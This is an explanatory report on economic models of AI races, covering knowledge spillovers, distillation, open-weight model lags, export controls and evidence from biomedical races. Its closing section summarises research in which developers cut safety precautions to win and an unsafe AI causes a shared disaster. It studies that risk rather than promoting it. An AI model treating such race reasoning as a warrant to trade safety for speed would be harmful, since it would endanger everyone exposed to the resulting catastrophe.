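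The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that laggards can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. If a leader sells its AI abroad, others can learn from it, and foreign factories that use the AI would build many of the new machines outside the leader's borders. To stop this, a government would have to block sales its own companies want to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

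A commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong argues that secrets would be much easier to keep if AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human employees would know enough to leak it and no human spies could join the project. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, unless they attacked it or cut off its trade. Rivals could still take apart the products that the leader sells.

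Not every country with access to a leader's technology catches up. Income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mali fell further behind despite two centuries of access to known technologies, while Japan closed most of a similar gap within a few decades. A laggard's chances therefore depend both on whether the leader's knowledge leaks and on whether the laggard can use it.

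## Spillovers between rivals and between fields during a race

Firms can copy a leader, just as lagging countries can. A *rival spillover* is knowledge that one competitor produces and another can use without paying the full cost of producing it. It spreads through published papers, products that engineers take apart and employees who change jobs. These spillovers shorten leads and change how much research competitors want to do. A lead in one field can also carry over to another. For example, a company with better AI than its rivals may also become better than them at developing drugs.

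### Why leaks can discourage or encourage research

A firm has less reason to pay for a discovery if its rivals also benefit. In a 1988 model by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, two firms sell the same product and do research to lower their production costs. A fraction v of each firm's saving also reaches its rival. At a given level of sales, the profit from a little more research is proportional to 2 − v, so it is half as large when the rival gets the full saving (v = 1) as when it gets none (v = 0).

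Each firm does exactly half as much research with full leakage as with none. Its costs still fall by the same amount, because it gets the results of its rival's research for free. Costs fall most when half of each saving leaks, so leakage can reduce research effort without slowing progress. When more than half leaks, the two firms would do more research if they planned it together, while still competing for customers, than if they planned it separately.

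In this model, knowledge reaches the rival automatically. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm has to do research itself to understand and use others' discoveries, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, explain that spillovers can therefore raise an industry's research effort, since a firm that does more research can learn more from its rivals.

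Aghion and Jaravel describe a follower's growth with an equation that can be written as:

follower's growth = growth from its own innovation + m × (1/a − 1)

Here a is the follower's technology as a fraction of the leader's, and m is how intensively it imitates. If m is 0.05, a follower at half the leader's level gains 5 percent a year from imitation, while one at 80 percent gains only 1.25 percent. Suppose the leader grows by 4 percent a year and the follower's own innovation adds 2 percent. The follower then settles at about 71 percent of the leader's level, where imitation adds the other 2 percent.

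However, m may fall as the gap widens, because a follower far behind may lack the skilled workers or credit to copy the leader. It could then keep falling further behind. Skilled workers also tend to move towards the leader, which makes the problem worse.

### Separating shared knowledge from lost sales

One firm's research can help another by producing knowledge it can use, but it can also hurt the other firm by taking its customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects in data on US firms by measuring how close firms were in technology and, separately, in product markets. A chip maker and a phone maker, for example, may use similar technology without competing for customers. They attributed a firm's gains from research by technologically similar firms to shared knowledge, and its losses from research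 by firms with similar products to lost sales.

Firms with similar technology may also increase their research together because a new opportunity benefits them all. To rule out this explanation, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research, much as Liu and Ma did.

They found that the benefit of shared knowledge outweighed the harm from lost sales. The return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. Small firms benefited others less because more of them worked in technological niches. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers of broadly similar size. They estimated that the ratio of social to private returns on an additional dollar of research had risen from 3 to 4.

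These ratios suggest that much of the value of research goes to other firms, but they do not show how much goes to direct competitors. Knowledge that helps a firm in another industry does not reduce the inventor's lead. The ratios are also averages across many industries, and the data end before the current competition in AI.

Benefits to other firms can discourage research, for example on cancer. A successful trial of two drugs in combination can raise sales of both, even if one company paid for the whole trial. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, reports work with Rebekah Dix that found companies were less likely than publicly funded researchers to test combinations. Companies often waited to test another firm's drug until cheap generic versions were available.

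### When imitation keeps competitors close

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, model two firms that compete repeatedly. A follower must draw level before it can take the lead. If it does research at pace x, its chance of drawing level per unit of time is x + h, where h is the ease of imitation.

In the simplest version, a firm can lead by only one step, and the leader does no research until its rival catches up. The table shows the solution for a hypothetical industry in which a leader earns a profit of 1 a year, a follower earns nothing, and each firm earns 0.3 when they are level. Research costs 5 times the square of its pace, and the interest rate is 5 percent.

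| Ease of imitation (h) | Each firm's pace when level | Follower's pace | Share of time level | Advances in the best technology per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 21% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 43% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 71% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 89% | 0.11 |

Easier imitation makes each firm do less research because a lead does not last as long. But it also keeps the firms level more often, and only level firms try to improve on the best technology. A little imitation therefore speeds up progress here, while a lot slows it down.

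Aghion and colleagues find a similar pattern when firms can lead by more than one step. The main exception is that even a little imitation can slow progress when competition for customers is almost perfect. However, a follower in their model can close any gap with a single success, which makes catching up easier than it would be for, say, an AI company that cannot buy enough chips.

### How far behind the followers in AI are

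The best-measured gap in AI is between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of 3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at 4 months, or 8 points on the index.

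The lag is longer on some specialized tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on such tasks for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with 6 to 10 months for previous open-weight models. The shorter figure is for narrow tasks and the longer one for extended simulated attacks. CAISI, a US government testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

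More recent figures for general capability depend on which index is used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a progress index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On this index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

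Artificial Analysis's main index suggests a larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for the best closed model and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the scores do not prove that the lag has grown.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If so, a measured lag of four months could be almost eight. But private testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, and a poorly configured provider can lower a model's score. Closed developers may also have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the true lag longer.

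### How followers keep up with less computing power

These lags are short given how much less computing power the followers have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If research effort triples every year and no knowledge leaks between developers, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's effort should be about two years behind. A lag of four to nine months would mean that followers close roughly two thirds or more of that gap. This comparison is rough, since other open-weight developers may have more computing power than these two.

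Gains in algorithmic efficiency explain only part of how followers make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. If efficiency triples every year, matching a given model takes about 30 percent less computing power after four months and two-thirds less after a year. Followers must also save computing power in other ways.

Developers can benefit from a rival's research through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it. It does not require much data. Developers can distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude, while Tom's Hardware notes that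 several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

Distilled models lose more ability the smaller they are. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require broad knowledge. A model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well on many kinds of problem.

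Followers can also copy methods. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several competitors followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold2 within seven months, despite limited public information. In both cases, the leader's success showed others what was possible, even though they lacked some details.

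Publishing less cannot keep a successful approach secret for long once a product is on sale, but it can force followers to work out for themselves which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't remove most of the cost of research. It is unclear how much recent secrecy has lengthened followers' lag behind the leaders, because distillation and access to chips have changed at the same time.

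Researchers who move between rivals carry knowledge in both directions, but this movement may favour the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

### How a lead carries over between fields

Suppose two competitors each work on both AI and biotechnology, and each uses only its own discoveries. As in the network model of Davidson and colleagues, progress in one field raises research productivity in the other. Let s_B be the long-run spillover from AI to biotechnology, and s_A the long-run spillover from biotechnology to AI.

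On a path of balanced growth, each competitor's technology in a field satisfies:

log A = r × log R + s × log (technology in the other field) + constant

Both competitors have the same constant, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms give the long-run leads:

log lead in AI = r_A × log (AI effort ratio) + s_A × log lead in biotechnology

log lead in biotechnology = r_B × log (biotechnology effort ratio) + s_B × log lead in AI

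If the competitors differ only in their AI effort, the solution is:

log lead in AI = r_A × log (AI effort ratio) / (1 − s_A × s_B)

log lead in biotechnology = s_B × log lead in AI

The factor 1 / (1 − s_A × s_B) is the multiplier of this two-field network, which adds up the gains as spillovers pass back and forth between the fields. With more fields, the vector of log leads equals (I − S)^−1 times a vector whose entries are r times the log of each field's effort ratio, where I is the identity matrix and S is the matrix of spillovers.

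For example, suppose one competitor puts twice as much effort as its rival into AI and as much as its rival into biotechnology. If r_A is 1, s_B is 0.5 and s_A is 0.1, the multiplier is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The competitor's technology is eventually 2.07 times as good as its rival's in AI and 1.44 times as good in biotechnology. If s_B is 1 and s_A is 0.5 instead, the multiplier is 2, and the competitor's technology is eventually 4 times as good as its rival's in both fields.

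If the product of the two spillovers reaches 1, the lead keeps growing rather than settling at a stable gap. Growth in two linked fields becomes explosive at the same threshold.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the two spillovers. The biotechnology lead would also appear slowly. If biotechnology improves by 2 percent a year and its β is 2, the leader needs about 17 years to get halfway to its eventual biotechnology lead on a logarithmic scale, even if it leads in AI from the start.

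### How leakage shrinks the carried-over lead

The follower may also be able to use the leader's technology, for example by buying access to its AI. Suppose this closes a given share of the gap in the tools that the two competitors can use for research in the other field, again on a logarithmic scale. Both spillovers then shrink by that share:

| Share of the gap that access closes | Leads with spillovers of 0.5 and 0.1 (AI, biotechnology) | Leads with spillovers of 1 and 0.5 (AI, biotechnology) |
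|---|---|---|
| None | 2.07, 1.44 | 4.00, 4.00 |
| 50% | 2.02, 1.19 | 2.21, 1.49 |
| 90% | 2.00, 1.04 | 2.01, 1.07 |
| All | 2.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 1.00 |

A company that sells access to its best model can keep its lead in AI but lose most of its advantage in biotechnology, since rivals can use the model for their own biotechnology research. This leakage matters most when the links between fields are strong, because it also weakens the multiplier those links create.

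Copying the AI itself, by contrast, reduces the lead in both fields. If copying halves the effect of everything that widens the AI gap, then with spillovers of 0.5 and 0.1, the leads fall to 1.43 in AI and 1.19 in biotechnology.

The measured lags give a rough idea of how large a carried-over lead could be. If AI efficiency triples every year and a follower can download models four months behind the frontier, the leader's AI is about 1.44 times as efficient as the follower's. With an s_B of 0.5, the leader's biotechnology would eventually be only 1.2 times as good. With a permanent lag of nine months, it would be about 1.5 times as good. The true gap may be larger, because the best models also use more computing power.

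### When to compete in both fields

A competitor that cares only about biotechnology may still benefit from doing AI research. If it cannot use anyone else's AI, it gets the best biotechnology from a fixed budget when:

AI spending / biotechnology spending = s_B × r_A / r_B

If s_B is 0.5 and r is 1 in both fields, it should spend a third of its budget on AI. If r in biotechnology is only 0.5, AI's share rises to half, because additional biotechnology research then achieves less.

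The choice changes if the competitor can buy or download AI. A specialist that spends everything on biotechnology has 1.5 times the biotechnology budget of a company that spends a third of the same total on AI. With an s_B of 0.5 and an r of 1, the broader company does better only if its own AI is more than 2.25 times as good as the AI available to the specialist. If the specialist's AI is four months behind, the broader company's AI is only 1.44 times as good, so specialization is better. With a nine-month lag, it is 2.3 times as good, which is about break-even, provided that the broader company can reach the frontier in AI with a third of its budget.

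A follower in AI can also lead in biotechnology by doing more biological research. If its rival's AI is twice as good and s_B is 0.5, the follower can match the rival in biotechnology with 1.4 times the rival's research effort when r_B is 1, twice the effort when r_B is 0.5, and almost six times the effort when r_B is 0.2. If access to the rival's AI closes half the AI gap, the effort needed when r_B is 0.2 falls to about 2.4 times the rival's. Low returns in biotechnology therefore make it hard to compensate for worse AI with more laboratory work.

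Existing expertise can also affect which competitor leads in a new technology. In Lensman's model, established firms are better at improving the current technology, while new firms prefer one with more room for improvement. Concentrating research in a few firms helps them build expertise faster, but it can delay or prevent a switch to a better technology. Lensman argues that this explains the development of mRNA vaccines and may also apply to AI, where a few companies do most of the research. A competitor that is behind in an established part of biotechnology could therefore lead in a newer one.

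### What export controls and secrecy change

Export controls on chips reduce the follower's research effort, while secrecy and defences against distillation reduce leakage. Without leakage, halving the follower's AI effort has the same effect as doubling the leader's, so in the first example it creates leads of 2.07 in AI and 1.44 in biotechnology. If access to AI from elsewhere closes half the AI gap, the biotechnology lead falls to 1.19. Chip controls therefore have little effect on biotechnology if the follower still has access to good AI.

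Export controls can also reduce leakage indirectly, because followers need computing power to test the ideas they copy. But the controls give followers more reason to develop their own chip supplies. The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that open-weight models soon became prominent as Chinese laboratories tried to catch up. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

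Restrictions tightened in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that new US rules limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in other Asian countries, and that Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases as a result. Anthropic also strengthened its defences against distillation in October. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, but the news article gives no method for this forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November does not yet support it.

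Epoch AI thinks the gap between US and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. After that, the gap depends on Chinese chip production, chip smuggling and rentals, and future export rules. Frontier companies could also widen the gap by using their best AI to speed up their own research, even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

Secrecy also has disadvantages for the leader. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales that could pay for more research. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) reports that US AI companies want the government to regulate distillation, which would protect their models while letting them keep selling access. Leaders also learn from followers, since frontier companies read academic papers and can study open-weight models. If followers respond to secrecy by publishing less, the leader loses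 some of that knowledge.

Less leakage can also slow the leader. In the hypothetical industry with step-by-step competition, reducing the ease of imitation from 1 to 0.5 speeds up progress because firms have more to gain from a lead, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0 slows it because the leader spends more time without a close rival.

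## Evidence on racing from biology and medicine

If only the first to succeed gets a prize, a competitor should speed up when its rival does, and each discovery should leave less for everyone else to find. Biology is a good field for testing these predictions because companies and scientists often work on the same disease or molecule at the same time and leave dated records.

### Do drug companies respond to their rivals?

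In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested both predictions on the ten drug companies whose records they also used to study scale and scope. A company may compete with one rival on heart disease and another on depression, so its total research budget is little evidence of racing. They therefore compared spending on individual research programmes over more than 17 years. They looked only at drug discovery, not clinical trials.

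In *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics, Cockburn compares the theory to a gold rush. News of a find should bring many prospectors at once, and each nugget one of them digs up should leave fewer for the rest.

Companies might also raise their spending together because a scientific advance has made an area more promising for all of them. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life science papers each year and treated each one as the possible start of a race. A programme's budget depended almost entirely on its budget the year before. Rival companies' budgets were only weakly correlated, and the correlation did not persist once they controlled for scientific opportunities. Changes in rivals' spending were not correlated.

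The evidence supported the second prediction less well. A company whose competitors produced 10 percent more important patents per research dollar than average itself produced about 2 percent more. Rivals' discoveries therefore seem to have helped a company more than they used up its opportunities.

These results are evidence against a simple race in which companies match each other's spending, but Cockburn and Henderson do not claim to have ruled out strategic behaviour. For example, race theory predicts that a company will give up if it falls too far behind, which would also weaken the correlation between budgets. Drug companies rarely start or stop programmes, so a response could take longer to appear than the study allowed for. They could also respond without changing their budgets, by working faster or choosing different molecules.

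Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton, in the same OHE volume, found that drug companies often worked in parallel. They studied 19 types of drug on the UK market. The first drug of each type had the market to itself for 6.5 years on average if it arrived in the 1960s, but for only 2 years if it arrived in the 1990s. Since a drug takes 12 to 15 years to develop, a follower that arrives two years later must have started long before the leader's launch. The sample probably exaggerates the change, because it includes only types with at least two drugs. A type that first appeared in the late 1990s and got its second drug ten years later would be missing.

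Parallel work isn't necessarily wasteful. Companies developed at least 12 ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, but patients respond differently to similar drugs, so doctors may have to try several. Cockburn also points out that if companies learn from one another, one company's spending on a drug understates the research needed to discover it.

### How competition affects the quality of research

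In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether scientists do less careful work when they expect competition. In their model, spending longer on a project improves the result but raises the risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most.

Hill and Stein tested this with 20,434 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public database that also supplied data for the AlphaFold2 studies. Each was the first published structure of its protein. They measured a project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it in its first three years, using only what a researcher could know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank.

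The database also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. The time between these dates excludes growing the protein crystals, which can take longer than everything else. Hill and Stein assessed quality by combining three standard measures, including the level of detail in the X-ray data and how well the proposed structure fits data that the team set aside for checking.

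In one study, projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to involve a late race between two teams. Scientists finished the high-potential projects two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those projects was about two thirds of a standard deviation lower.

However, important proteins might be harder to study. Controlling for the size of the protein reduced the quality difference by only about 10 percent, but size may not capture everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore compared other teams with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded and try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about publishing first, and only 19 percent of their structures appeared in a paper, compared with 83 percent of other teams'.

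If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of important structures, the structural genomics groups should show the same decline. The table gives the differences between high-potential and low-potential projects, calculated from Hill and Stein's regression results.

| | Structural genomics groups | Other teams | Difference attributed to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months shorter |
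| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 lower |

The structural genomics groups spent longer on important proteins, which suggests that these were somewhat harder. Subtracting their results removes the effect of difficulty if difficulty affects both kinds of team equally. This may not hold, because the structural genomics groups chose simpler and less studied proteins on average. If they also cared a little about being first, the subtraction removes some of the effect of competition too, and the true effect is larger than the estimate.

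A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. The biologists expected to finish in 11 months if they were told that another team was probably doing similar work, and in 17 months if they were told that they probably had no competitor. Those told of a likely competitor also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly. However, fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the survey, and people may not do what they say they would.

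Later versions of the same structures close about three quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement takes three years on average and usually requires a new experiment. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts all repeated structures, including ones no better than the original. Even the lower figure may include improvements that better equipment would have brought anyway. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure sooner.

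Structural biologists once informally limited these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Hill and Stein think this was efficient because growing the crystals is the uncertain step, where several attempts raise the chance of success, and a second team adds little after that. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

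### What the loser gets

How hard people race should depend on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017 in which each team had submitted its protein structure before the other's became public. Neither team could copy the other, so differences in how their papers fared mostly reflect the value of being first.

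The losing team's paper received 21 percent fewer citations and was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It still got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all. The split also depended on the laboratories' reputations. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65 percent of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent.

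Structural biologists in a survey expected to lose 59 percent of their citations if someone else published first, much more than scientists actually lose. They also put the chance of this happening while their own paper was under review at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the database.

In the simple patent race described earlier, with a λ of 1 and a $100 million prize that goes entirely to the winner, each of two firms spends $25 million. If they split the prize the way citations are actually split, each would spend only about $3 million. If they expected the split that the surveyed scientists predicted, each would spend about $10 million. Citations are not money, but the example shows that overestimating the winner's share can lead competitors to spend several times as much as they otherwise would.

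### The race for the human genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that supported the public project, increased its funding within days. Later that year, the project moved its completion date up to 2003 and added plans for an earlier rough draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

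Competition almost certainly brought the draft human genome forward, but the size of its effect is harder to estimate because sequencing machines were also improving quickly, and Celera's parent company sold the new ones to both sides. The draft was rough, with about 150,000 gaps, compared with 341 in the finished version described in 2004. Scientists could fill in the gaps, so the draft did not have to be thrown away, unlike a rushed protein structure.

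During the race, knowledge flowed mostly from the public project to Celera. The public project put new sequences online within a day, and Celera used them to assemble its own version. Celera let academics see its data but not redistribute it, and it charged companies for access. The protection these terms gave Celera ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, which took at most about two years.

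*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) compares genes under Celera's protection with genes that were already public. Williams found that the protection reduced later research and product development, such as genetic tests, by about 20 to 30 percent, and that the protected genes still lagged behind the others after they became free to use. Because the protected genes might have been less interesting to begin with, she also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased when the protection ended.

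Williams's estimate compares research on Celera's genes with what it would have been had those genes been public all along. Without Celera, some of them would have been sequenced later, so the estimate doesn't show that Celera's entry slowed research overall. Scientists may also have moved from protected genes to public ones, in which case total research fell by less than the estimate suggests.

Restrictions on access may also do more harm than patents. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had little effect on later research. A patent application makes the gene's sequence public, whereas Celera's contracts limited what people could do with its data.

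### Covid-19 vaccines

In the race to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, information was unusually open and more than one winner could earn large rewards. Scientists in China made the virus's genome public in January 2020, and developers began designing vaccines within days. Britain authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

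The US programme Operation Warp Speed supported six COVID-19 vaccine candidates, two using each of three technologies. It paid some developers for research and trials and agreed in advance to buy doses. Pfizer took no US money for development, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. By the end of February 2021, the United States had authorized three of the six candidates. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak immune response in older people.

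If each candidate has an independent 20 percent chance of success within a year, six candidates give a 74 percent chance of at least one vaccine, and twelve give 93 percent. The second six add much less than the first six, even though the teams do not interfere with one another. This kind of diminishing return does not require a λ below 1, because doubling the number of independent projects still doubles the rate at which successes arrive. In practice, the projects were not fully independent, because all six vaccines targeted the virus's spike protein and could have failed together if that had been the wrong choice.

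Funding extra candidates can be worthwhile despite diminishing returns, since a vaccine that arrives a few months sooner saves many lives. But the episode does not provide an estimate of λ, because no one knows how much later a vaccine would have arrived with half the money. Developers also benefited from years of earlier work on mRNA and related viruses. They overlapped trial phases and built production capacity before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and widespread infection let the trials produce results quickly.

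Time pressure may have caused mistakes here too. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some trial participants half doses. Hill and Stein think this probably happened because of the rush. The mistake made the results harder to interpret, and correcting the trial would have required new participants.

### What carries over to AI

The finding that people rush when they expect competition probably applies to AI companies, but rushed AI work may be harder to detect and correct. Structural biologists have standard measures of quality, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment for about $120,000. AI companies have better tests of a model's capabilities than of its safety. Few organizations could afford to retrain a leading model, and nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

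Vaccine developers also had to meet a regulator's standard before selling a vaccine. The FDA required at least 50 percent effectiveness and asked for a median of two months of safety data after vaccination. Companies could save time by overlapping trial phases, but not by skipping that evidence. In most countries, AI companies can release a model without prior approval, so competition has more influence on how much they test.

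Drug patents usually last 20 years from filing, though rivals can sell similar molecules. AI companies rely more on secrecy and terms of use, so Celera's restrictions are a closer comparison than drug patents. Williams's results suggest that even short restrictions can hold back other people's research. However, AI followers have often caught up within months, and many can pay to use the leader's model in the meantime.

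The largest uncertainty is how much the winner gets. Drug discovery offers many prizes, which Cockburn gives as a reason why companies do not seem to race in the way the simplest models predict. AI companies also compete for many customers and products, so today's market may be similar. If AI did all the research and r were above 1, a small lead could grow and make coming first far more valuable. AI developers may also race hard because they believe this will happen, even if it does not.

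## Speed and safety in models of the AI race

Firms that go too fast in an ordinary patent race mainly waste money. In an AI race, firms that neglect safety to save time may also cause a disaster. Researchers have therefore modelled races in which each competitor chooses how much risk to take and a disaster harms all of them. Most of these models represent research very simply, and only some of their conclusions depend on λ or r.

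### Taking risks to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

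Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. When μ is close to 0, no team takes any precautions.

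The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger because a team's own lack of safety harms it only if it wins. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But with four rivals it wins only a fifth of the time instead of half, so the extra risk is less likely to harm it.

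Information about capability raises the danger because a leader that knows its lead is small has to cut safety to keep it. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting safety would help it.

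In some cases, more teams or more information can make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal (a high μ), adding teams reduces the risk because the winner is more likely to be highly capable. With a μ of 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. When enmity and μ are both low, teams can also be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

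The model does not include research effort or time, so λ and r do not appear in it. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In practice, a team might cut safety to move staff and chips into research. If λ is low, this adds little speed, which has much the same effect as a high μ. A low λ should therefore make the race safer, but adding teams would still usually make it more dangerous.

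### Luck and knowledge of rivals

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Performance is again capability minus safety, but it now affects only the odds of winning:

odds that state 1 wins = exp(m × (performance of state 1 − performance of state 2))

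The parameter m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent of the time when m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. In the example that Emery-Xu et al. plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

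 The conclusion of Armstrong and his co-authors that openness is dangerous therefore holds mainly when small leads are decisive.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts that a state takes more risks when it thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's true position. They illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing how many they had. The United States privately believed it was far behind and built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. This fits the prediction, but the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. Building more missiles is also not quite the same as cutting safety.

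Decisiveness is the closest counterpart to λ in these models, because when either is low, extra effort does less to improve the odds of winning. If λ is well below 1 in AI research, as it is in most other fields, a short race is not very decisive, and knowing more about rivals is more likely to reduce the danger. The opposite could be true if AI did all the research and r were above 1, because small leads would then grow.

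### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

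Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's summary of the work, a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win. The critical size also determines whether extra resources improve safety. When there are few firms, giving each more computing power can make AGI safer, because they use some of it for safety.

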